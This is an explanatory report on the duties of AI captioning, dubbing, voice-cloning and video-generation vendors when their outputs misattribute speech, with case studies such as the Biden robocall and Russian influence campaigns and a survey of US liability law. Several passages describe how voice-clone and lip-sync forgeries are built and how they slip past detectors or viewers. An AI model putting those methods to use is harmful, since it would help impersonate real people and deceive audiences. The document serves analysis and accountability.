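# Duties of AI media-tool vendors when their outputs are used to misattribute speech

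## How editing and captioning tools attribute false words to real people

AI media tools are apps and web services that caption, translate, dub, edit or generate recorded speech. People use them to add subtitles, publish a video in a second language, fix a misspoken word or make a presenter video without a camera. Each of these functions can change the words that a viewer reads or hears. When the speaker is a real person, the result can be misattributed speech, which is words presented as those of a person who did not say them or who meant something materially different by them.

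A vendor is a company that offers such a tool to the public. Examples are the makers of CapCut, a video editor; Descript, which lets users edit a recording by editing its transcript; and HeyGen, which makes videos of talking avatars. YouTube is also a vendor because it makes captions and dubs for the videos it hosts. The duties a vendor can fairly be given depend first on what each function does to the words. Functions range from cutting, which adds nothing to a recording, to video generation, which may not need a recording at all.

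### Cutting and reordering

A cutting tool removes, copies or moves pieces of a recording, so the speaker did say every word that remains. The false attribution comes from what the cut removes, such as a "not", the question the speaker was answering, or the time that passed between two remarks.

The best-known recent dispute of this kind did not involve AI. On January 6, 2021, before the attack on the US Capitol, Donald Trump spoke to supporters in Washington for about 70 minutes. He told them they would walk to the Capitol to "cheer on our brave senators", and more than 50 minutes later he said "We fight like hell", according to Arise News in *BBC apologises to Trump but rejects compensation demand*. The BBC current-affairs programme *Panorama* joined the remarks in a 12-second passage of a documentary that aired on October 28, 2024. Trump said all of those words, but in a different order,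 according to Klasfeld (2026) in *BBC calls its portrayal of Trump’s Jan. 6 speech ‘accurate’*.

The BBC apologised in November 2025, days after two of its leaders had resigned. In its correction, quoted in Axios' *BBC formally apologizes to President Trump for documentary edit* (2025), it conceded a "mistaken impression that President Trump had made a direct call for violent action". Trump sued for defamation, the claim that a false statement of fact has harmed someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, as The Dispute Index's *Trump says the BBC's January 6 edit defamed him* (2026) explains. On November 10, 2026, a federal judge in Florida let the defamation claim proceed without ruling on its merits, according to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump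 defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). The BBC has since taken a harder line, telling the court on December 1 that anything the edit implied was "true or substantially true". Klasfeld reads this as a claim that the speech did help to incite the attack.

Nobody in this case disputes that Trump said the words. The disagreement is over what the edit made them mean. A word-by-word comparison of the clip with the transcript cannot settle that, and a synthetic-voice detector would find nothing. Trump nonetheless told reporters in March 2026 that the remarks were "AI-generated". Payne (2026) found in *BBC Did NOT Use AI To Fabricate Trump's Jan. 6, 2021, Remarks* that this phrase appears nowhere in the original lawsuit.

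AI comes into cutting at one point, the join. A plain splice leaves a small jump in the sound or a mismatch in the background noise, which forensic examiners look for, according to *Partially Edited Audio* (2026), an overview of the techniques. Descript offers to regenerate the words on either side of a cut. According to *Can you hear the edit?*, the company's account of the method, this makes the edit point inaudible. The wording stays the same, but the listener loses the clue that something is missing.

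### Captions and translated subtitles

Automatic captioning apps use a speech recognition model to convert sound into text, then lay the text over the picture in time with the voice. In *Use automatic captioning*, YouTube warns creators that automatic captions "might misrepresent the spoken content" because of accents, dialects, mispronunciations or background noise, and tells them to always review the captions.

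Recognition models also hallucinate, outputting words that correspond to nothing in the recording. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran seven leading models on recordings of company earnings calls and paid annotators to mark the invented words in 3,611 short clips. Each model invented words in between 21 and 44 percent of the clips. These rates are far higher than ordinary ones because the researchers had picked the clips on which the models disagreed most. For ordinary rates, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found invented content in about 1 percent of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's recognition model. Some 38 percent of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. That is roughly four transcripts in a thousand, enough to affect many people if an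 app is popular.

Most of the inventions in *HALAS* were stock phrases such as "thank you", "okay" and "yes". Even these can misrepresent a speaker, as when a "yes" appears after a question the speaker did not answer. Barański and colleagues had a language model rate the inventions, and it rated more than a quarter as severely distorting the meaning, even for the models with milder errors. Inventions also appeared in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct, where a user skimming for mistakes is least likely to notice them.

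Users can also create false captions by typing them. CapCut (2026) tells users to fix errors by clicking any line and typing the correct text, which the app saves as they type, and a user can enter fabricated words the same way.

For translated subtitles, the app recognises the speech and then translates the recognised text, as in the "Translate to" setting that CapCut's *How to Recognize Bilingual Subtitles?* describes. A recognition error therefore passes into the translation, where fluent phrasing can hide it, and the translation can also get an idiom or a name wrong. Most viewers who rely on the subtitles cannot check them against the voice.

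### Synthetic voices and faces

AI dubbing replaces subtitles with speech in the new language. According to YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing*, the feature is on by default for eligible creators, and in some languages the dub copies the pitch and intonation of the original. YouTube acknowledges on the same page that the tool has difficulty with proper nouns, idioms and jargon. Viewers can therefore hear a mistranslation in something close to the speaker's own tone, although YouTube marks the video as "auto-dubbed" in its description. Creators can review a dub before publication and withhold it, but they cannot edit it.

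Re-synthesis changes words inside a genuine recording. In Descript, a user highlights part of the transcript and types up to 250 characters of replacement text, which the app generates in the speaker's voice. The model removes the selected audio and fills the gap, matching the voice and room noise to the surrounding audio and taking the words from the transcript. Older methods generated a word separately and spliced it in, which left a seam at each end. A small edit can reverse the meaning of a statement. *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026) gives the example of "I support this policy" becoming "I oppose this policy". In edits of this type, the false part makes up only 2 to 7 percent of the utterance.

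Descript lets users replace words only if the original speaker has an authorised AI copy of their voice in the app. The company says the underlying model can pick up a voice from five or six seconds of the neighbouring audio, and that it does not intend the technology "to put words in someone else's mouth". The model would therefore work without the authorised copy, but Descript chose to require one.

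Voice cloning goes further than editing because it doesn't need an existing sentence to alter. A voice clone is a synthetic voice, built from recordings of a real person, that can speak any text. Current systems need only a few seconds of audio, and one recent model removes a flaw that used to expose many clones. *HeyGen Voice* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes a system that keeps the speaker's voice from an everyday recording but takes the acoustics from a picture, so a clone made from a phone message can sound like a person standing in a cathedral. A user can then attribute false words to that person by typing a script and choosing a plausible setting. HeyGen requires verified consent from the person whose voice a user clones.

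Lip-sync dubbing replaces the speech in a video and alters the mouth to match. If a forger only lays new audio over old footage, viewers may notice that the lips don't match, and redrawing the mouth removes that risk. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) treats this as a threat distinct from face swapping, because the video shows the right person and only the message is false. Its detector, which compares lips and sound frame by frame, averaged about 96 percent accuracy on one test set but did worse on footage from Video-Retalking, a program that redraws mouths. Lip-sync dubbing also has legitimate uses, and YouTube is testing it on selected channels to make dubbed speakers look natural.

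Full video generators, such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, produce the picture and speech together. They don't need an original recording, so a person who denies the statement may have none to compare with the video. Viewers attribute the words to that person because of a likeness or a name someone put in the title.

### Tool error and deliberate misuse

In some of these cases, a speech recognition or translation system produced the false words by mistake, and the user published them without checking. In others, the tool worked as intended and the user entered the false words. Vendors need different measures for each. Better recognition and a prompt to review the text reduce errors, but they do not stop a user from replacing an accurate caption with a false one. Checking that the person whose voice or face is used has consented can stop an impersonator, but it will not catch a hallucinated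 "yes" in a video that the speaker uploaded.

How much of the output a tool generates is a poor guide to whether false words come from the tool or its user. The tool's own errors matter most in captioning, even though captions leave the recording unchanged. A voice clone generates all the audio, but the words normally come from a script that somebody wrote. Dubbing is harder to classify because the system both chooses the words and generates the speech.

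Some conduct falls between error and misuse. A user may spot a caption mistake and leave it in because it is funny or useful. An editor may unintentionally create a false impression by shortening a speech to fit the time, which is how the BBC at first explained its edit.

### An invented example: the councillor's clip

In this invented case, a town councillor speaks for 40 seconds at a public meeting about selling a playing field to a builder, and the council posts the video online. The councillor says, "I won't vote for the sale until residents have had their say," and later, "I have met the builder once, in this room." A user downloads the clip, opens it in a vendor's editing app and makes two changes.

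- **(a) The subtitles.** The app captions the first sentence correctly. The user types over it, so that the subtitle reads, "I'll vote for the sale whatever residents say." The sound stays as it was.
- **(b) The voice and lips.** The user builds a voice clone from other council recordings, replaces the second sentence with "The builder has been generous to me," and has the app redraw the councillor's mouth to match.

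The user then posts the clip on a video-sharing site and mentions neither change. The councillor has not agreed to the changes or the posting. A careful listener can catch the false subtitle, but many people watch with the sound off. A viewer would have to find the council's own video to catch the false sentence.

Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, collected 569 recorded incidents and 1,067 direct reports of harm from voice technology, including a case in which a school athletic director used a voice clone to attribute racist remarks to a principal. They argue that attackers have reason to choose people whose voices are useful to them and whose legal protection is weak. In that respect, a councillor is a more likely target than a film star, because local politicians have to speak in public and few have the legal help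 a celebrity does.

### Who sees and who controls what

Four parties are involved between the councillor speaking and the clip reaching the audience. The model developer trains the recognition, voice or video model. The vendor builds the app around it, the user operates the app, and the finished clip appears on the host platform.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training data; requests to the model, if it runs the model itself | What the model can do; licence terms; any watermark built into the output |
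| Vendor | The uploaded clip, the first transcript, the typed changes and the account, if the work happens on its servers | Which functions exist, who may use them and on whose voice; marks on the exported file |
| User | The original clip, the changes and the reason for them | The wording, the export and the posting |
| Host platform | The finished clip, the uploader's account, the audience and any complaints | Labels, reach and removal |

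The councillor is absent from the table, since the person misquoted sees only the published clip, if that, and controls nothing.

One company may have several of these roles. HeyGen trains its own voice model and sells the product built on it, so it cannot blame a supplier. When YouTube dubs a video, it is both vendor and host. A model developer may also play no part in running the tool. Barański and colleagues ran their seven models from publicly available code, and a vendor that does the same on its own machines sends nothing back to the developer.

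In the case of the councillor's clip, the vendor may hold both the correct caption and the false one, but it doesn't know where the clip went. The host platform knows who posted the clip but has never seen the original. Tracing a published clip to the account that produced it usually requires information from both companies. An outsider will often need legal process to get it, such as a subpoena, warrant or court order that compels a company to hand over data.

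### Intermediaries and safe harbours

In law, an intermediary is a service, such as a web host or social network, that stores or passes on other people's content. A safe harbour is a rule that protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post. Safe harbours exist because a site that receives millions of uploads cannot check each one, and would have to delete anything doubtful if it were as liable for them as a newspaper is for its pages. Some are close to unconditional, while others protect the service only if it acts promptly once it learns of unlawful material. A broadcaster has no such protection for its own documentary, because it selected the words and their order.

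The site that hosts the councillor's clip is an ordinary intermediary, but the vendor is harder to classify. When the user typed the false subtitle, the app stored and displayed the user's text, much as a word processor does. For the voice change, the user wrote the sentence, but the vendor's system generated the sound and the moving lips, which no user uploaded. If the app had hallucinated the false caption unprompted, the words would have come from the vendor's system alone. By this reasoning, a vendor's claim to be a mere conduit is weakest when nobody intended any harm, which is uncomfortable for vendors that treat caption errors as a minor quality issue.

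Even if a vendor falls outside a safe harbour, the councillor would still have to prove a claim, such as defamation, against that vendor.

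## Documented misuse and how vendors responded

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. The message told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both. Regulators, courts and journalists have since established most of how the clip was made and, unusually, part of what the vendor did.

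### The Biden robocall

The US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), used emails, payment records and interviews to reconstruct how the calls were made. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 a.m. on January 20. The acquaintance made the clip with software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions by 10:13 a.m. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work. The next evening, a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the clip. On Kramer's instructions, it displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party as the caller ID.

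The first public evidence of which tool made the Biden robocall came from Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), wrote in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* that the company had cut the 39-second recording into 155 segments and compared its traces with those of 122 speech generators. Pindrop estimated a 99 percent likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components."

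Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, reported that ElevenLabs' own public detector at first gave the recording of the phone call a 2 percent likelihood of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs, but gave 84 percent for a copy that Pindrop had cleaned. Anyone who had only the phone recording and the vendor's detector would have wrongly cleared the vendor. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, removed the remaining doubt in late February when he came forward as the acquaintance in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024).

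ElevenLabs acted quickly once it had Pindrop's findings. A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that the company learned of the findings in the week of the primary, traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account. Their article appeared on January 27, so the suspension came no more than six days after the calls. By then voters had already received the calls, the last of which went out at 7:12 p.m. on January 21.

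At the time, ElevenLabs said publicly only that it could not comment on specific incidents. It later said it had deactivated the account, according to a CNN interview with Carpenter that ABC17 News carried.

It is less clear what the company told investigators. Its cloning feature required a credit card, so it should have had billing details for the account, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it had passed them on. On February 6, more than a week after the suspension, the state still could not confirm press reports that the clip came from ElevenLabs, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). To identify the tool that September, the FCC cited Pindrop's analysis and NBC's reporting, but no record from ElevenLabs.

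ElevenLabs also had limited means of catching the clip beforehand. Murphy and colleagues reported that five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation, while its platform had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. Five people listening full time would get through about 1 percent of that. The company's rules also had a loophole, since they allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell that the clip was parody. Carpenter told CNN that he had already made other imitations for Kramer, including one that sounded like Senator Lindsey Graham. If he used the same account for those, its history showed a pattern of imitations before the robocall.

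Investigators reached Kramer through the telephone network, without needing to know which tool had made the voice. He had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call because he had falsified the caller's number. But the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces calls back from one carrier to the next, led the state to Life Corporation in Texas within about two weeks. Life identified Kramer as the client in a subpoena response dated February 7.

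The penalties varied, and most of them had little to do with voice cloning:

- **The federal fine.** In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, an offence that does not depend on what a call contains. It counted 3,000 verified calls at $1,000 each and doubled the sum because the conduct was egregious. Kramer never contested it.
- **The telephone company.** Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the network, faced a proposed penalty of $2 million. It settled for $1 million and agreed to vet its customers more thoroughly.
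- **The criminal trial.** In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had admitted to creating the calls and told the jurors that he meant them as a warning about AI.
- **The civil suit.** In November 2025 a federal court entered a default judgment against Kramer, who never appeared. The League of Women Voters, a plaintiff, said that the order bars him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. The Center Square reported damages of $7,500 for each of three voters.

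The League sued three companies that carried the fake voice (Lingo, Life and the firm that placed the calls), and all three settled. ElevenLabs, whose software generated the voice, was not a defendant.

ElevenLabs tightened its rules over the following months. By July 2024 it was automatically blocking the voices of political figures and had given Reality Defender, a detection company, access to its models and data, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024). Before the November election, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) set out a ban on mimicking candidates and elected officials and did not mention the parody exception. The company also described a block list of hundreds of politicians and celebrities whose voices the tool would refuse to reproduce. It said it would report users to the authorities "if appropriate".

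ElevenLabs presented these steps as election preparation and did not mention the robocall. It also did not publish how many attempts the block list had stopped, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

### Influence operations

Kramer left emails and payments in the country that was investigating him. Operators abroad are harder to reach, even when researchers can name them.

Operation Undercut is a propaganda campaign that aims to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm. *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (Recorded Future, 2024) describes 1,190 videos, built from 233 transcripts, in a sample of 400 accounts. Many had AI voiceovers, in six languages. Recorded Future's researchers judged that the operators had "very likely" used several commercial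 tools, including ElevenLabs. The researchers had used ElevenLabs' own detector, according to ARPU's *AI Voice Generation Used in Russian Influence Campaign*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. ElevenLabs had not replied to TechCrunch's questions when that article appeared in December 2024.

The tools mainly added fluent narration. Recorded Future usually heard a Russian accent in the English videos with a human narrator, and a synthetic voice removes that accent. The misattribution came from genuine quotations from Western leaders, which the operators took out of context. A consent check on voices would not have caught this, because the voices did not belong to the people quoted.

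OpenAI had already found part of the campaign. In May 2024 it reported that a Russian operation was using ChatGPT to write and translate comments for the website 9gag. Most of the 9gag accounts that Recorded Future later identified date from June 12, two weeks after that report, which suggests that the operators started again. In February 2025, Recorded Future (2025) was still advising media organisations to monitor Undercut, among other networks. The campaign attracted very little engagement, so the lack of a stronger response probably did little damage in this case.

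Operation Overload, another Russia-aligned campaign, does clone individuals' voices. *Stolen voices* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed 135 items from the first three months of 2025. In about 40 percent of the videos, the operators had added AI-generated speech to what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers. They cloned academics roughly four times as often as people from other sectors. ISD attributes this to viewers trusting a professor's authority without knowing the professor's voice.

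According to a report in the AI Incident Database, these videos open with the speaker introducing themselves on camera, often naming a university such as Cambridge or Harvard, then cut to other footage while the voice seems to continue. The forger therefore needs no lip-sync dubbing, and the introduction makes the rest believable. One target was Alan Read, a professor at King's College London, whose university had posted the source footage as a reel. Mosolova reports in *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* that he discovered the fake when an obscure account tagged him in it.

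ISD did not name the voice tool, so no vendor had to explain itself. About 80 percent of the posts its analysts found were still on X when ISD published its findings. Only one post reached a large audience, with more than 4.2 million views. It falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. But a clip with few views can still harm a professor if students or an employer see it. A block list of politicians and celebrities would not have covered such targets.

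Volume is part of the method. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted nearly 600 falsified items after September 2024. Other groups also clone voices. *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes "manipulated voices" in a campaign against the French presidential hopeful Raphaël Glucksmann. It attributes the campaign to Storm-1516, a Russian-linked group.

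### A school principal in Baltimore County

The incidents that Sharma and colleagues collected include one in which an athletic director used a voice clone against his school's principal. On January 17, 2024, a recording began spreading online in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. According to The Banner, one of the Instagram accounts that carried it has more than 340,000 followers. Eiswert had to leave the school temporarily. In *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), he described how the clip had changed his life.

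Reports conflict about which tool made the recording. Lapin (2024), relying on the *Baltimore Banner*, reported in *Former Pikesville High Employee Arrested for Trying to Frame Principal as Racist* that police said the athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had used the school's network to reach OpenAI software and fake the recording. GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reported that the tool was unclear. A network record of a visit to a company's site doesn't alone prove that the company's software produced the audio. OpenAI is not known to have commented on the claim, and no other vendor is known to have acknowledged that its tool made the clip.

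Police alleged that Darien had searched for AI tools on the internet connection of the school where he worked and sent emails about the recording. They arrested him on April 25, more than three months after the clip appeared. A year later he entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts, without admitting guilt, that the evidence would convict him, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. According to Newsday, the plea was to a single charge of disrupting school operations, and the original charges had included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was already in custody in a separate federal case.

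Like Kramer's federal fine, the conviction was not directly for attributing false words to somebody. Eiswert's case also shows that identification can be slow to help a private person. News organisations and forensic specialists were examining the Biden clip within days, while Eiswert waited more than three months for an arrest.

### The Carney video and its open label

A video that spread on TikTok the day before Canada's April 28, 2025 election showed Liberal leader Mark Carney announcing that the government would phase out older cars. The footage came from a real address about US tariffs, but the words were fake. According to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, the caption credited the audio to Fish Audio, a free voice-cloning tool whose name also appeared on the video. TikTok displayed a tag saying that the creator had labelled the video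 as AI-generated.

The video carried the marks that campaigners usually ask for, but comments on TikTok showed that some viewers still took it as real. It had more than two million views there when disinformation researchers at DFRLab examined it. In early May, after Carney had won, two posts of the video on X drew about 2.4 million and 1.5 million more views. An American commentator then repeated the false claim to almost four million viewers without showing the footage, so a label on the video could not have warned them.

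TikTok suspended the account that posted the original video, which disappeared from the site, although four posts with other versions remained. AFP Canada's fact-checkers had already debunked an earlier AI-generated video by the same user. DFRLab reports no response from Fish Audio and does not say whether the company closed the user's Fish Audio account. Fish Audio could have acted without forensic work because its name was on the clip. The user may have needed only an account with the company to make another clip.

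### Influencers' faces and party accounts

In the autumn of 2026, researchers at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found misuse on a larger scale. They identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that added AI voices to videos of real influencers and altered the footage so that the influencers appeared to say the new words (Serapio, 2026, *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*). Over three months, about 3,000 such videos drew more than 20 million views, an average of roughly 6,700 each, so the reach came from the number of videos.

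One target of the fake videos was Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old commentator who was posting about Alberta's referendum. He learned of them when his followers sent them to him. Other videos concerned elections in British Columbia and Quebec and the US midterms. The researchers concluded that somebody outside North America, possibly in east or south Asia, ran the network, but they could not establish who. Serapio's report does not name a tool either, so Bennett has no obvious vendor to complain to.

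American party organisations, by contrast, publish such clips under their own names. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, posted an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. In it he says, "Every day gets better for us," and then breaks into an exaggerated grin. Schumer did say those words, but to a reporter for a written interview, about how well his party's message on healthcare was going. The committee's spokesperson defended the video by saying the words were Schumer's own, according to Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake*.

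The defence is partly right, since the committee invented no words. But in the video it invented a tone and a facial expression, and it removed the subject he was talking about. Whether this misattributed speech to him depends on whether it materially changed his meaning. The BBC's edit of Trump raised the same question.

On November 10, 2025, an account that calls itself the official team account of Republican Mike Collins's Senate campaign posted a video of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat. In it, Ossoff appears to say of farmers hurt by the government shutdown that he "wouldn't know" because he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Duke (2025), in *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown*, transcribed the clip and found no record that Ossoff had ever spoken the words. A notice in very small letters in the corner said that the video was AI-generated.

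The public does not know which tool was used in either case. Gizmodo suggested that the Schumer clip was made with something like Google's Veo 3, but it was guessing from the clip's appearance. Tracing the clips to a tool would add nothing to what the public knows about who was responsible. A vendor's own rules would matter more, because a policy like the one ElevenLabs published in 2024, which bans political campaigning with its tools, would give the vendor grounds to close the account behind such a clip, whether or not the clip was labelled.

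### What the responses achieved

| Case | Tool, and how anyone knows | Vendor's known response | What happened to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, 2024 | ElevenLabs: Pindrop's analysis, then the maker's own account | Suspended the account within six days; tightened its rules later | FCC fine and civil judgment for Kramer, who ordered the clip; acquittal at his criminal trial |
| Operation Undercut, 2023 onwards | "Very likely" several tools, including ElevenLabs: researchers' analysis | No reply to TechCrunch | Still on Recorded Future's watch list in 2025 |
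| Operation Overload, early 2025 | Not public | None known | About 80 percent of posts still on X |
| Pikesville principal, 2024 | Disputed: police pointed to OpenAI software | None known | Four months in jail |
| Carney video, 2025 | Fish Audio: the user's own caption and the name on the video | None known | TikTok suspended the account |
| McGill network, 2026 | Not public | None known | Operators unidentified |
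| Schumer video, 2025 | Not public | None known | Party committee defended it |
| Ossoff video, 2025 | Not public | None known | None known |

In five of the eight cases, nobody has publicly established which tool made the clip. In the other three, the evidence ranges from a confession to a probability judgement. This uncertainty matters for any duty that begins when a vendor receives a complaint, because the person misquoted often cannot tell which company to contact.

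No vendor stopped any of these clips before it reached an audience. ElevenLabs' suspension at most prevented further use of one account, and Balasubramaniyan expected future attackers to use a different system. A working block on Biden's voice could have stopped the robocall, at least on that platform, but it would not have protected Read, Eiswert or Bennett. To protect them, the vendor would have needed to check that the person whose voice or face was used had agreed.

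Efforts to identify the people responsible worked better, though mostly without the vendors. Telephone carriers and subpoenas led investigators to Kramer, and the school's network records helped lead them to Darien. Both men were within reach of local investigators. Removal by host platforms reduced the harm only partly, because copies of the Carney video and the Overload posts survived.

These cases are a biased sample, because an impersonation that a tool refuses to make leaves no clip to report, and because journalists and researchers look hardest at elections and famous people. ElevenLabs may appear twice partly because it has many users and offers a public detector. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist, told Murphy and colleagues that the ElevenLabs detector is among the first he tries because the company's software is so common. A vendor with no public detector is harder to identify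 as the source of a clip, so openness can make a company's record look worse than a less open competitor's.

The sample also leans towards cloned voices and deliberate deception. No investigator or reporter in these cases tied a clip to CapCut, HeyGen, Descript or Captions (Mirage's video app). This is weak evidence about those companies' conduct, because most of the tools used remain unknown. Caption errors are almost absent from the public record because false subtitles rarely make the news.

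## Vendor liability in the United States

US law is unsettled on whether the maker of a voice tool can be liable to the people its output harms. The League of Women Voters' lawsuit over the Biden robocall did not resolve the question, because it named three companies but not ElevenLabs, which made the voice tool. Anyone who sues a vendor over a misattributed clip must first overcome a federal statute that can end the case before the court considers any evidence. They must then prove a claim, usually under state law.

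### Section 230 and who supplied the words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American safe harbour for intermediaries. Its core sentence, quoted in the magazine Reason, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A company is itself such a provider if it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content, according to the definition quoted by Baran, Kim and Halberstadter of the law firm Katten. The words "in part" mean that one clip can have two providers, so a vendor whose system helped to create a false sentence is not protected merely because a user wrote it.

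A service does not lose its immunity by making ordinary edits to users' posts. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court for the western states said that a website may correct spelling or trim a post for length. But the court said a website loses its immunity if it deletes the "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork", because the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel. By that reasoning, an app that displays a caption typed by the user keeps its immunity, because it adds nothing to the falsehood. A speech recogniser that drops a "not" makes the same change the judges described, although no court is known to have ruled on an automatic caption.

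The most important ruling on generative tools so far is Bouck v. Meta Platforms, which a federal court in northern California issued on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. One advertisement appeared to show the television businessman Kevin O'Leary promoting a group that shared stock tips, according to Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers made the advertisements with Meta's AI tools.

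The court held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if its tools had themselves generated the fraudulent text and images. In the court's hypothetical, a scammer asks for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns, and the tool adds new lines about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck". The court reasoned that the scammer did not come up with those lines, so "it was all Meta". Baran and colleagues call the holding unprecedented and point out that a company sued as the creator of content may be liable without knowing what its customer was doing. For some claims, such as false advertising under federal law, the plaintiff does not have to prove intent.

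On the same day, the same judge reached the opposite result in Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, another case about allegedly fraudulent advertisements (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026, *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*). Baran and colleagues cite Suddeth for the rule that a tool is neutral if it only increases engagement with an advertisement. On this view, a tool that suggests keywords is also neutral if the advertiser may accept or refuse them.

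Bouck is weaker authority than its reception suggests. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and the ruling does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs eventually lost because federal securities law displaced their claims, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), so no court examined what Meta's tools had written. Still, the ruling fits a trend. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the dismissal stage.

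Some lawyers still argue that Section 230 protects generative tools. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the US Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. But Taamneh concerned whether Twitter had aided terrorists, not whether Section 230 applied, and the algorithm passed on videos that other people had made. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told Reason that a company loses its immunity if it contributes to content. Companies seem to have doubts too. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot maker Character.AI did not plead Section 230 in a prominent lawsuit, and that no court had definitively settled the question.

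A weaker argument against liability is that a language model only rearranges words from its training data. *Defamation by Chatbot*, in the Daily Journal, recounts the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's reply that people also rearrange words they have seen and are still liable for the defamatory sentences they put together.

Voice cloning falls between the two Meta cases. Meta's tool allegedly invented lines, whereas a voice cloner reads the exact sentence the user typed, and a vendor will argue that its software treats every script alike. The speaker will reply that the typed sentence was harmless until the vendor's system produced it in their voice. The speaker's argument seems stronger, since the false claim is that this person said the words. No appeals court is known to have decided the question.

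Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state laws protecting a person's voice and face. The Ninth Circuit limits it to federal intellectual property law, while the Third Circuit extends it to state publicity claims, so the same lawsuit could be barred in California but allowed to proceed in Pennsylvania.

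### Defamation

A person suing for defamation must show a false statement of fact about them, publication to somebody else, fault, and usually harm. Publication is difficult to show against the vendor of a cloning tool, because the app returns the file only to the user, who knows the sentence is false. The damage comes when the user posts it. This difficulty does not arise when YouTube dubs a video, because YouTube both generates the foreign-language words and shows them to viewers.

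Fault is even harder to prove. A politician or celebrity must prove actual malice (knowledge that the statement was false, or recklessness about whether it was), as Trump must against the BBC. Software has no beliefs, so a court would look at what the vendor's staff knew, and they usually know nothing about the clip before a complaint arrives. A private person generally needs to prove only negligence. In a case over an invented caption, the vendor's testing, known error rate and warnings would be relevant evidence of that.

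In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT invented an accusation that he had embezzled money. The court found neither negligence nor actual malice. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that the tool makes mistakes. The ruling would be less helpful to a vendor of dubbing software, because people who watch a dubbed clip on another site never saw the vendor's warnings.

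### The right to one's voice: Lehrman v. Lovo

State law governs the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial uses of their identity. The most detailed ruling on how it applies to a voice-cloning vendor is *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025). In that July 2025 ruling, a federal judge in New York decided which claims two voice actors could bring against Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration.

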